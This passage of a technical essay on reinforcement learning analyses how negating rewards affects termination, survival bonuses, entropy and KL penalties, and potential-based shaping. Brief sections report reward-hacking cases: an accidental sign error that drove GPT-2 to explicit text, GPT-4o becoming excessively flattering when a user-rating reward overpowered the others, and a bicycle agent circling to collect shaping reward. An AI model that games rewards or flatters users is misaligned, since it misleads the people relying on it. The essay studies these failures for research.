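| DoorKey | a goal behind a locked door | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | any of four doors | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| RedBlueDoors | the blue door, even if the red one is shut | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| DistShift | the goal or lava | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The two columns with constant rewards are in effect a direct test of negation. An agent that gets +0.69 per step never completes any task. An agent that gets −0.69 per step solves Empty every time, because only reaching the goal ends the episode. It does worse in DoorKey, where an ending is hard to reach, and in RedBlueDoors, where it can end the episode more easily by opening the blue door. Jena and colleagues explain that in GoToDoor the agent heads for the nearest door, which should be red a quarter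 of the time. Their text gives a matching success rate of 0.25, but their table gives 0.38.

Training the discriminator barely helped with the positive reward formula. The agents still wandered until the time limit, so in these tasks the sign of the reward affected their behaviour more than what the discriminator had learned about the expert.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, reduces the problem to a pair of environments, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. Both have three states and a limit of 10 steps. The agent always moves from the first state to the second, where it can go back or move to the third, which ends the episode. The environments differ only in reward, which is always +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. Alternating between the first two states until the limit gives a return of 10 in EarlyTerm+ and −10 in EarlyTerm−, while leaving at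 the first opportunity gives 2 and −2, so the best policy in one task is the worst in the other.

Each algorithm ran for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third, meant to be the same algorithm, had the opposite pattern. Anyone who tested on only one of the two tasks could have concluded that a broken implementation worked perfectly. The reinforcement-learning baseline, which received the true rewards, came close to the expert in most runs, so the fault lay in the sign of the learned rewards, not in the tasks.

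A method that learns rewards from comparisons between behaviours failed in another way. It compared segments of equal length and ignored how episodes ended. In these tasks, all segments of equal length earn the same total reward, so the comparisons provided no training signal and the learned reward stayed at its random starting values. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance.

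The pair is also a quick check for code that negates rewards. A minimiser trained on EarlyTerm+ should leave after two steps, as a maximiser does on EarlyTerm−. A random policy takes 3.875 steps on average, so the two behaviours are easy to distinguish. The normalised scores are harder to interpret. Freire and colleagues set the random policy to 0 and the optimal one to 1, so the worst policy scores about −0.3 on EarlyTerm+ but −3.3 on EarlyTerm−. They cut off scores at −1, which hides how far the worst policy falls below random on EarlyTerm−.

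On larger control tasks, the pattern depends on whether a fall ends the episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated robots. HalfCheetah and Reacher normally run for a fixed number of steps, while the other four can end early. The table shows returns for five of the formulas, scaled so that 1 is roughly the expert's return.

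| Robot | Can end early | −log(1 − D) | log D | Neutral | D | e to the power D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.11 | −0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Hopper | yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.24 |
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | no | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

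All five formulas work about equally well when episodes have a fixed length, but log D, which is always negative, fails every time when episodes can end early. Comparing the last two columns, D and e to the power D, comes close to testing the effect of adding a constant. D runs from 0 to 1 and e to the power D runs from 1 to about 2.7, so e to the power D is roughly a stretched version of D with 1 added. Using it instead of D makes no difference for the two robots with fixed-length episodes and worsens results for the other four. Wang suspects this is because the reward never falls below 1, which gives an agent a high reward even for behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's.

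Wang concludes that survival bias is perhaps less widespread than people thought. These tasks can't support that conclusion, because the expert also survives on a walking robot, so the bias pushes the agent in the right direction. The neutral formula's failures fit an observation by Kostrikov and colleagues that the discriminator easily recognises a clumsy agent early in training. Most neutral rewards are then negative, and the agent learns to end the episode before it has learned anything else. But termination doesn't explain everything, since on BipedalWalker the neutral formula failed with one learning algorithm and did very well with another.

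### When the code mistakes a time limit for an ending

These effects all follow from real terminations. Code that wrongly treats a truncation as a termination also values the future at 0. This underestimates the future return when later rewards are positive and overestimates it when they are negative, so negating the reward reverses the error.

Kobayashi considers overestimating an endpoint's value more dangerous than underestimating it. An agent that underestimates an endpoint looks for others, which wastes time but may turn up something better, while an agent that overestimates it keeps returning there. For a return-minimising policy, though, both errors can be equally harmful.

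An agent starts by pressing one of two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 20 and ends the episode. Button B gives a reward of 1 and locks the agent into pressing it forever, for the same reward each time. With γ = 0.99, B has a return of 100, so the minimiser should press A. Suppose that a time limit cuts episodes off after 10 steps, that the code treats this as termination, and that the agent can't observe the time step. Once the agent is locked in, one update in nine wrongly leaves out future rewards. The learned value v then solves v = 1 + 0.99 × (8/9)v, which gives 8.33. The first press of B therefore appears to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 8.33 = 9.25, which is less than 20, so the minimiser presses B.

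| Rewards under R | A | B, true value | B, learned value | True minimum | Found minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for A, 1 per press of B | 20 | 100 | 9.25 | 20 | 100 |
| −20 for A, −1 per press of B | −20 | −100 | −9.25 | −100 | −20 |

The found minimum is 80 too high in both rows, but in the first the agent stays when it should leave, and in the second it leaves when it should stay. The first row also shows that an agent's estimate can lie below the true minimum, even though the actual return of its policy never can. An experimenter should therefore measure the found minimum by running the policy, not by using the network's value estimate.

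*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* uses the name partial-episode bootstrapping for the correct treatment of truncation. An agent trained this way on Hopper, in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps. On Hopper and on a two-legged walker, the algorithm with partial-episode bootstrapping clearly beat its standard version when both trained in 300-step episodes.

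Current software does this routinely. *rl-triton* (2026) describes fast GPU code for these calculations, which takes the value after a truncation from a separate input because the next entry in memory already belongs to a new episode. The code works unchanged with a negated reward, as long as the environment correctly reports whether each episode terminated or was truncated.

An experimenter can also make the error small by running episodes longer than needed. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the reward lost after n extra steps by M γⁿ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest reward in absolute value. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, reducing the loss to 1 takes about 460 extra steps. The bound doesn't depend on the sign of the reward, so the same extension works for R and −R.

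Some evaluations make the opposite error and assume the worst about a truncated episode. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes robot tasks in which the evaluator assumes that no timed-out attempt would ever have succeeded. This underestimates the policy, which might have succeeded with a little more time. When the policy is a minimiser, such a rule could produce an estimated return lower than any policy can reach.

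If the time limit is part of the task, negation can change whether the agent needs to know the time. In an example from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can stay put for 0 or jump for 1 into a trap that gives −1 at every later step. With a limit of 10 steps, the best policy waits until the last step and jumps, for a total of 1, which requires knowing the time. The return-minimising policy jumps at once, for a total of −8, and doesn't need to know the time.

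### Deciding what an ending is worth

A minimiser that ends every episode after two steps, or one that never ends any, may be correct but unhelpful. Several changes to the environment can make the minimiser do something more informative, but each also changes the task, so the result is no longer the minimum of the original task.

One option is to give the absorbing state a reward k of the experimenter's choosing. Every policy then gains k/(1 − γ) and loses k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), where T is again the length of the episode. Only the second part differs between policies, so paying k after the end ranks them exactly as subtracting k from every earlier reward would. For the robot in the hall, k = −1 makes jumping worth −13.6 and waiting still −10, so jumping becomes the worst policy. When the experimenter negates the rewards, k has to change sign too. Code that negates only the rewards coming from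 the simulator and then adds a fixed k for the ending does not satisfy the sign identity. (Potential-based shaping, a later topic, raises a similar question about what to add at the final state.)

Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator learn k from the expert's own endings, with an extra input that marks the absorbing state. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, agents with the positive reward learned quickly with this change but failed completely without it, even with 600 demonstrations. But a single k can't distinguish good endings from bad ones. In GoToDoor, where every door leads to the same absorbing state, Jena and colleagues got a success rate of only 0.26 with their own version of the method. An experimenter who sets k by hand can avoid this by giving each kind of ending its own value, such as one for the door and another for the pit.

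Another option is to make all episodes equally long. Filling the remaining steps with zeros does not change any returns, because termination already means zero reward from then on. The extra steps must carry rewards from the task, for example by returning the robot to the hall after each ending. Over 10 undiscounted steps, jumping every time then gives −30, waiting gives −10 and crossing gives 30 on average. The robot can no longer avoid later rewards by ending early, so the minimiser is the policy with the lowest return over a fixed number of steps. If every step gives +1, all policies tie, because their returns under that reward differed only in how long the robot survived.

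An experimenter can also switch termination off and let the simulation continue after a fall or a crash. This shows how low the return can go when the agent cannot end the episode early. The test is meaningful only if the reward formula gives reasonable values for a robot lying on the floor, which its designer may never have checked. For instance, many walking robots receive a survival bonus, and the lowest return can depend on whether a fallen robot still collects it.

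Kobayashi's remedy is to lower the value after termination by a correction that shrinks as the agent's value estimates settle. It works well for its purpose. The double pendulum with 10 subtracted from its reward recovered from 35.5 to 8,132, which means the agent kept balancing under a reward that favoured falling. A minimiser trained this way could likewise keep balancing when letting the pendulum drop would give the lowest return. Because the correction changes during training, the result also doesn't match any fixed definition of the worst policy.

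| Treatment of endings | Question it answers | Worst policy for the robot in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Termination worth 0, as in the original task | What is the lowest return in this task as defined? | wait |
| Absorbing state with a chosen reward (here −1) | What is worst if having ended there is itself bad? | jump |
| Restart until a fixed number of steps (here 10) | Which behaviour earns least in a given time? | jump, repeatedly |
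| Termination switched off | How low can the return go with no way out? | depends on what the robot earns in the pit |

Only the first row is suitable for measuring the return range of an existing benchmark, even if the minimiser's behaviour is dull. The highest return comes from episodes that end at 0, so the lowest must come from the same environment. An experimenter who wants to see how badly a robot can move should use one of the other rows, then retrain the best policy under the same rule before comparing the two policies.

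## Survival bonuses, action costs and penalties: which terms to negate

Rewards for simulated robots usually add a task term, such as forward speed, to a survival bonus for staying upright, and subtract a small penalty for large actions. The negated reward therefore favours moving backwards and taking large actions, and penalises the agent for every step it stays upright. These incentives can conflict, and their weights determine which one prevails.

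The table below covers four standard benchmark robots. In the formulas, v is the forward speed in metres per second and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared actions, which are joint torques. The reward formulas and default weights come from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Humanoid* and *Half Cheetah* pages, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Robot | Reward R at each step | Largest action cost per step | Backward speed at which R falls to 0 |
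|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | 0.003 | about 1 m/s |
| Walker2d | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | 0.006 | about 1 m/s |
| Humanoid | 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost | 0.27 | 3.8 to 4 m/s, ignoring contact |
| HalfCheetah | v − 0.1‖a‖² | 0.6 | 0 m/s |

### Falling over or hopping backwards

Under −R, Hopper earns −1 − v + 0.001‖a‖² for every step it stays up. Termination is worth 0, so the robot should fall at once unless it can move backwards faster than about 1 m/s. Falling is easy, because the episode ends when the torso drops to 0.7 metres or leans by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

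Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so the undiscounted return is 125 times the sum of the seconds spent upright and the metres travelled forwards, minus at most 3 for the actions in a full episode of 1,000 steps. The documentation lists a return of 3,800 as the threshold for good performance, which corresponds to about 22 metres in 8 seconds. A robot that falls on the spot after collecting 20 bonuses has a return of 20. A robot that hops backwards at 2 m/s for the whole episode has a return of 125 × (8 − 16) = −1,000. The true minimum could therefore be close to 0 or far below it, depending on whether this body can hop backwards quickly, which can't be determined from the reward formula alone.

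The robot also starts at rest and needs time to reach full speed. Suppose it can at best accelerate evenly to 1.4 m/s backwards over the first second and then hold that speed. Its total return is then about −310, far below the 20 for falling. At γ = 0.99, however, the slow start counts for more, and the discounted return is about 21 for hopping backwards and 18 for falling. An agent trained to minimise the discounted return should therefore fall, even though hopping backwards has a much lower total return.

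Walker2d has the same weights and a second leg, and its torso can lean by up to one radian before the episode ends. In versions 2 to 4, the left foot had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, while version 5 uses 1.9 for both, so a minimum found in one version may not hold in another.

Version 5 also changed the survival bonus. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, earlier versions gave the bonus on every step, even when the robot was "unhealthy", meaning it had fallen or left the permitted range. When a fall ends the episode, the change affects only the last step. One point is a tiny fraction of a good policy's return of 3,800, but it is 5 per cent of the return of a policy that falls after 20 steps.

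If the experimenter switches termination off, a fallen robot in version 5 receives no bonus, and its reward is its forward speed minus the action cost. The minimiser should fall over and drag itself backwards. It no longer has to exceed 1 m/s, because every metre it moves backwards lowers the return by 125, however long it takes.

### Humanoid's larger bonus

Under −R, the Humanoid agent loses 5 units of reward for every step it stays upright. To offset this, it would have to run backwards at almost 4 m/s, which is a brisk pace even for a person running forwards. The return-minimising policy is therefore probably to fall.

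Even a quick fall earns the robot about 90 in survival bonuses, though. The torso starts at 1.4 metres and the episode ends when it drops below 1.0. Free fall over that distance takes about 0.29 seconds, or 19 steps. Toppling backwards lowers the return slightly, by about 83 per metre. The lowest return on Humanoid is therefore probably positive, and an experimenter who assumed it was 0 would set the bottom of the return range too low.

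The contact cost, a penalty for hitting things hard, could change this result, and the documentation describes its cap in two ways. The reward formula caps the squared contact force at 10 before multiplying it by 0.0000005, which makes the cost negligible. The parameter list instead caps the cost itself, which would allow up to 10 per step, twice the survival bonus. In that case, the minimiser might do better by staying upright and stamping, provided it could produce squared forces that add up to more than 10 million at every step.

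The difference matters much less when maximising return, because hard contact is penalised either way. An experimenter can check which cap applies by logging the contact cost during training. In version 4, a bug kept this cost at 0, so the worst policy may also differ between versions 4 and 5.

### HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah has no survival bonus and never terminates, so its minimiser gains nothing by falling over. The minimiser should run backwards for all 1,000 steps (50 seconds). Because the action cost is negated too, it also earns up to 0.6 per step for large actions. Under the original reward, a cheetah that thrashes on the spot at full torque has a return of −600, compared with 0 for one that lies still.

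Running backwards at 5 m/s gives a return of −5,000 before the action cost. Full torque at every joint probably isn't the fastest way to run, so the minimiser has to balance speed against effort. Raising ‖a‖² by 1 lowers the reward as much as running backwards 0.1 m/s faster. A cheetah trained on −R may therefore look clumsier than one trained only to run backwards, yet have a lower return under R.

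### Three ways to negate a composite reward

An experimenter may want to negate only the task term, so that the robot doesn't fall over immediately or waste energy. This gives the agent a different problem from minimising the original return. The next table shows three options for Hopper.

| Construction | Training reward | What the agent minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Negate everything | −1 − v + 0.001‖a‖² | J under the full reward |
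| Negate the task term, keep the bonus and costs | 1 − v − 0.001‖a‖² | distance forwards plus effort, minus a bonus for time upright |
| Negate the task term, drop the bonus, keep the costs | −v − 0.001‖a‖² | distance forwards plus effort |

The undiscounted scores of four behaviours show when the choice matters. The figures leave out the action cost, which is at most 3.

| Behaviour | Return under R | Score: negate everything | Score: keep the bonus | Score: drop the bonus |
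|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on the spot after 20 bonuses | 20 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Stand for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hop backwards at 0.5 m/s | 500 | −500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Hop backwards at 2 m/s | −1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

If the robot can hop backwards at 2 m/s, all three constructions make it do so. If its top backward speed is 0.5 m/s, negating everything makes it fall, with a return of 20 under R, while the other two make it hop backwards, with a return of 500. Keeping the bonus is a sensible way to train a robot to walk backwards, but only negating everything gives the minimum of J under the full reward.

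Keeping the costs has a limited effect as long as the experimenter negates everything else. For any policy on HalfCheetah, let F be the expected total of the forward term and C the expected total action cost, so that J = F − C. A true minimiser has totals F₁ and C₁. A policy trained with the cost left as a cost minimises F + C instead, and has totals F₂ and C₂. Then F₂ + C₂ ≤ F₁ + C₁, and subtracting 2C₂ from both sides gives

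F₂ − C₂ ≤ (F₁ − C₁) + 2(C₁ − C₂).

The resulting return therefore exceeds the minimum by at most twice the difference in action costs. Over a full episode, this is at most 1,200 on HalfCheetah and 6 on Hopper. Mishandling the survival bonus can leave the return much further above the minimum, because the bonus is hundreds of times as large as Hopper's action cost.

Researchers sometimes deliberately reverse only the task term. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. A Chinese blog post, *元强化学习算法* ("Meta-reinforcement-learning algorithms"), reproduces code for a version of HalfCheetah with two running directions. The program picks +1 or −1 at random, multiplies the forward speed by that number and subtracts the same action cost in both cases. Leaving the action cost unchanged makes sense when the goal is to run efficiently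 in either direction.

Software that reports the reward terms separately makes such constructions easier. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper* is a version of Hopper with a vector reward, whose entries are forward motion, jump height and action cost. Weights of 1, 0 and 0.001 recover the original reward, so an experimenter can reverse the sign of one weight and leave the others unchanged. But the vector has no separate entry for the survival bonus, so it is worth checking where the bonus enters before changing any signs.

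Negating the total reward is a safer way to find the true minimum than rebuilding the reward from its parts. The Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 lists several errors in the separate terms that earlier versions reported. One field sometimes held the contact cost instead of the action cost, and sometimes the action cost without its weight. Someone who built a negated reward from those fields could have trained on the wrong reward even with every sign correct.

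### Entropy bonuses

Many algorithms add their own terms to the reward. The most common is an entropy bonus, αH, where H measures how random the policy's choice of action is and α sets the weight. The bonus keeps the agent from settling on one action too early. It is part of the training method, not of R, so it should stay positive when the experimenter negates R. The agent then maximises −J + αH.

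The entropy bonus makes the learned policy's average return somewhat higher than the true minimum. In the ledge example from the first section, crossing gives an average return of 7 and jumping gives −5. With α = 10, the best policy for the combined objective jumps only 77 per cent of the time, for an average return of −2.2. With α = 1, it jumps almost always. To reduce the error, an experimenter can lower α towards the end of training, or have the final policy take its most likely action instead of sampling one.

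If a programmer also negates the entropy bonus, the agent maximises −J − αH. With a finite number of actions, the solution is still correct in theory, because a deterministic policy that minimises J also has the lowest possible entropy, 0. In practice, the agent loses reward for trying different actions and may settle on a poor choice before it has explored the alternatives. With continuous actions, such as torques, the solution is no longer correct even in theory, because the entropy of a continuous distribution has no lower limit. The agent can keep raising its score by making its choice of torque more precise, regardless of what the robot does.

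### The KL penalty in language models

The same problem is more serious in language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue book passages in a positive, happy tone. Human raters picked the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores r to the kind of text they chose. GPT-2 then learned to write high-scoring text through reinforcement learning.

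The training reward also contained a KL penalty, with the original model ρ as the reference policy:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)].

Here x is the passage, y the continuation and β the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own continuations, the log ratio is the KL divergence, so the objective is r − β·KL on average. There are two ways to negate it:

−r − β·KL reverses the score and keeps the penalty.

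−r + β·KL reverses both.

With the KL penalty in place, the agent favours low-scoring text that the original model, ρ, might plausibly have written. Ziegler and colleagues show that the best policy for r − β·KL gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρe^(r/β). Replacing r with −r changes this to ρe^(−r/β). Likely continuations with low scores become more likely, and continuations that were almost impossible under ρ generally stay rare unless their scores are extremely low.

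Reversing the penalty rewards the agent for departing from the original model. The KL divergence is a convex function of the policy, so the objective has its maximum at a corner, where the policy always produces the same continuation. That continuation has the highest value of −r − β log ρ, and the last term is very large for text that the original model would almost never write.

A small example with β = 1 shows the difference. The original model has three possible continuations: a friendly sentence (probability 0.6, score 2), a hostile one (0.399, score −2) and gibberish (0.001, score 0).

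| Objective | Friendly | Hostile | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| r − β·KL (normal training) | 98.8% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| −r − β·KL | 2.7% | 97.3% | under 0.1% |
| −r + β·KL | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| r + β·KL | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Both objectives with a reversed penalty lead to gibberish, whatever the sign of r. The effect would be at least as strong in the real model. GPT-2 chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the least likely token has a probability of at most 1/50,257. A continuation of 24 such tokens would add at least 260 to the KL divergence, whereas Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 in their sentiment experiments. Even at β = 0.1, this would add 26 to the reward. They had scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary text, so the content of the continuation would hardly affect the total.

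They also adjusted β automatically in some runs, raising it when the divergence exceeded the target. With the correct sign, this reduces the divergence, but if the sign is reversed, a larger β rewards divergence more, which causes β to rise further. Their rule allows β to grow by up to 2 per cent per update, a rate that would double it every 35 updates.

An entropy bonus cannot replace the KL penalty. The penalty −β·KL equals βH + β·E[log ρ], where H is the policy's entropy, ρ is the original model's probability for the text, and E is the average over the policy's output. The second term rewards text that is likely under the original model, which keeps the language natural. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with the correct sign on r, using an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human raters. Without the KL penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words and exclamation marks.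 With only an entropy bonus, it produced a different kind of nonsense text.

Whether to negate the penalty depends on what J includes. If J is the average score r, the penalty belongs to the training method and should keep its sign. The policy then trades a low r against a low penalty, and β determines how close it comes to the lowest r. But Ziegler and colleagues describe the KL term as part of the task in their style experiments, because the raters judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. If J includes the penalty, the correct negation is −r + β·KL, and a model that writes gibberish is the worst one by that measure.

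A penalty for bad formatting can also be negated or left unchanged. During training on the style tasks, a continuation without a full stop near the end received a fixed reward of −1. Negating only the scores still discourages unfinished sentences. Negating the penalty as well earns them +1, a reliable gain for an agent that has not yet found text with a score below −1.

### A sign error at OpenAI

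Ziegler and colleagues trained a minimiser by accident. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They note that reversing the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model learned to write text that had negative sentiment but was still natural language.

The formulas above imply that reversing both r and the penalty should give gibberish. They do not show the faulty code, but their account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R, including the penalty. Reversing R gives −r + β·KL, and reversing the sign of the penalty again gives −r − β·KL. This reversed the score but left the penalty unchanged, so the model still had to stay close to ordinary language.

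Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. Explicit text therefore received the lowest scores. With the sentiment reward reversed, the model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent, rather than the sad or angry stories that might have been expected.

Ziegler and colleagues write that raters gave such text "very low ratings", although in the published method raters only picked the best of four continuations. An earlier version of the project had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, so the bug may date from that stage. Those ratings would have shown clearly which text raters considered worst, whereas picking the best of four doesn't show how they ranked the other three.

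The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line, could have prevented it by letting any rater halt training. They call the result "maximally bad output" but report no scores for the run, so it is unclear how close the model came to the lowest achievable score.

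High scores in the same project, like low ones, depended on how raters applied their instructions. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that models trained to summarise articles learned to copy whole sentences, because raters preferred copied text and OpenAI had asked them only to ensure accuracy.

Later retellings tend to simplify the bug. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a post about a video on the incident, attributes it to "a single minus sign". One faulty line could have caused both reversals, but a single minus sign in front of the complete reward would also have rewarded the model for leaving natural language. The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* cites the incident and asks whether far worse outcomes from future AI are as unlikely as its author had assumed. The incident shows that a sign error can produce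 fluent, purposeful bad behaviour instead of nonsense, but it is little evidence of how often such errors happen or how long they would go unnoticed in a more closely watched system.

A composite reward can also go wrong when every sign is correct, if one term has too much weight. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Lambert's lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback summarise OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards. Standard benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version, though some expert testers felt that something was off. This kind of error is harder to notice than the sign error in GPT-2, which reading a few outputs would have exposed at once.

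## Potential-based shaping under negation

Designers sometimes add rewards only to speed up training, which is called reward shaping. For example, a robot that gets no reward until it reaches a door may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so the designer adds a small reward for each step toward the door. The agent trains on R + F, where F is the added term, but the designer still judges it by R.

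Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of F that never changes the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The same policies are then optimal under R + F and under R. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying R by a positive constant, any other change may alter the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

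Although the theorem is stated only for the best policy, exact potential-based shaping preserves the order of all policies, including which one is worst. Shaping therefore causes no trouble when an experimenter negates the reward.

### Why the whole ranking survives

An agent receives γΦ(s′) when it arrives in a state and pays Φ(s′) when it leaves, one step later. The payment is discounted by one more factor of γ, so the two cancel. Over a trajectory of T steps, only the first departure and the last arrival remain:

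Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The shaped return is therefore

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The term Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero if the episode terminates in a state with potential 0. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In these cases J falls by Φ(s₀) for every policy. Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this holds for any policy, and concludes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. By the same reasoning, minimisers stay minimisers. The return range and the normalised regret don't change either, because the maximum and minimum returns shift by the same amount.

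If γ = 0.9 and the potentials are 2 for the hall, 5 for the ledge, and 0 for the door and the pit, the robot in the hall receives a shaped reward of −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −1.2 per step for waiting and −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 1.5 for walking. The shaped reward for crossing is 7 − 5 = 2 on average, and for jumping it is −5 − 5 = −10.

| Policy | J under R | J under R + F |
|---|---|---|
| walk, cross | 5.3 | 3.3 |
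| walk, jump | −5.5 | −7.5 |
| wait | −10 | −12 |

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives another proof using the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. J is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so a linear program can search for the best counts. When Grześ adds potential-based shaping to the sum, the counts in the shaping terms cancel, and those terms reduce to minus the average potential of the starting state. This cancellation doesn't depend on whether the program maximises or minimises J, so the proof covers both cases.

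The condition that potentials be bounded matters in an endless environment. Suppose an infinite corridor has numbered cells, and cell n has potential 1/γⁿ. If an agent starts in cell 0 and always walks forwards, γᵀΦ(s_T) is 1 at every step T. If it stays in cell 0, this term is γᵀ, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Over an endless run, the agent that walks therefore gains 1 more than the agent that stays.

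In the undiscounted case, Klassen's slides require every policy to reach an absorbing state with probability one, and that state to have potential 0. Guaranteed termination is also what makes negation safe in stochastic shortest path problems. If the agent can continue forever, its total shaping reward after T steps is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which may keep changing with the agent's state and never converge.

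### Endings with a potential of their own

When an episode ends in a state with a non-zero potential, the agent receives that potential on arrival and no later step subtracts it. Grześ illustrates the problem with two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

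With only two endings, the error swaps the best and worst policies, so anyone who checks the best policy will notice it. With three endings, the error can change which policy is worst without changing which is best. In the next example, γ = 1, the starting state has potential 0, and only the worst ending has a non-zero potential.

| Ending | True return | Potential of the ending | Shaped return |
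|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Training on R + F still finds A, so the shaping looks harmless. Training on −(R + F) finds B instead of C, so the estimated minimum return is 3 instead of 1. A policy with a return of 4 then has a normalised regret of 6/7 (0.86) instead of the correct 6/9 (0.67).

Such potentials arise easily because designers often base the potential on distance to the goal, and a pit beside the door would then get nearly the same potential as the door.

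Let γ = 1, and let m and M be the lowest and highest potentials of the states where an episode can end. A policy that minimises the shaped return has a true return at most M − m above the minimum, because the leftover term differs by at most M − m between any two policies. In the example, the limit is 4 and the policy's true return is 2 above the minimum.

The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode terminates. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the whole shaping reward to 0 on the final step, but he found that this only moves the problem back one state, because the agent then keeps the potential of the last state before the ending, which can differ just as much between endings.

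Giving all endings the same non-zero potential C is also harmless without discounting if every policy terminates, but not with discounting, because the leftover term γᵀC then depends on the episode length T. If the door and the pit both have a potential of −10 and the hall has 0, jumping is worth −5.5 − 8.1 = −13.6 at γ = 0.9, while waiting is still worth −10, and jumping becomes the worst policy. An absorbing state with a reward of −1 per step had the same effect, since −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

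### Episodes cut off by a time limit

Grześ treats the last state before a time limit as terminal, so he requires its potential to be 0 in that episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. His rule suits algorithms that assign a value of 0 to the future however an episode ends, and he assumes that learning algorithms do this.

An algorithm that handles truncation correctly adds an estimate of the future return, so the last state should keep its potential. Suppose that γ = 1 and that the last state before the cut has a true value of 10 and a potential of 4. Its value under the shaped reward is 10 − 4 = 6. The agent receives 4 on arrival and the algorithm adds 6, which gives the correct total of 10. If the programmer follows Grześ's rule, the agent receives 0 on arrival and the total is 6, which is too low by the potential. The size and sign of this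 error vary from state to state, so a minimiser may learn to be in a particular state when time runs out.

The shaped return of a truncated run includes the leftover potential, so it is safer to record R separately and sum only R.

### Shaping that pays for going in circles

The best-known failure of shaping involves a reward term that is not derived from a potential. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward whenever it was heading towards the goal and lost none when it turned back.

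Klassen's slides simplify the bicycle example to a row of four positions, with the goal after the last. Each move along the row, in either direction, has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forwards along the row. The bonus raises the total reward for one move forwards and one back from −2 to 2 − 1 = 1. A potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next would also subtract 3 for the move backwards, returning the total to −2.

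The next table gives the returns at γ = 0.999 for an agent that starts in the first position. In the last column, the goal and the first position have potential 0.

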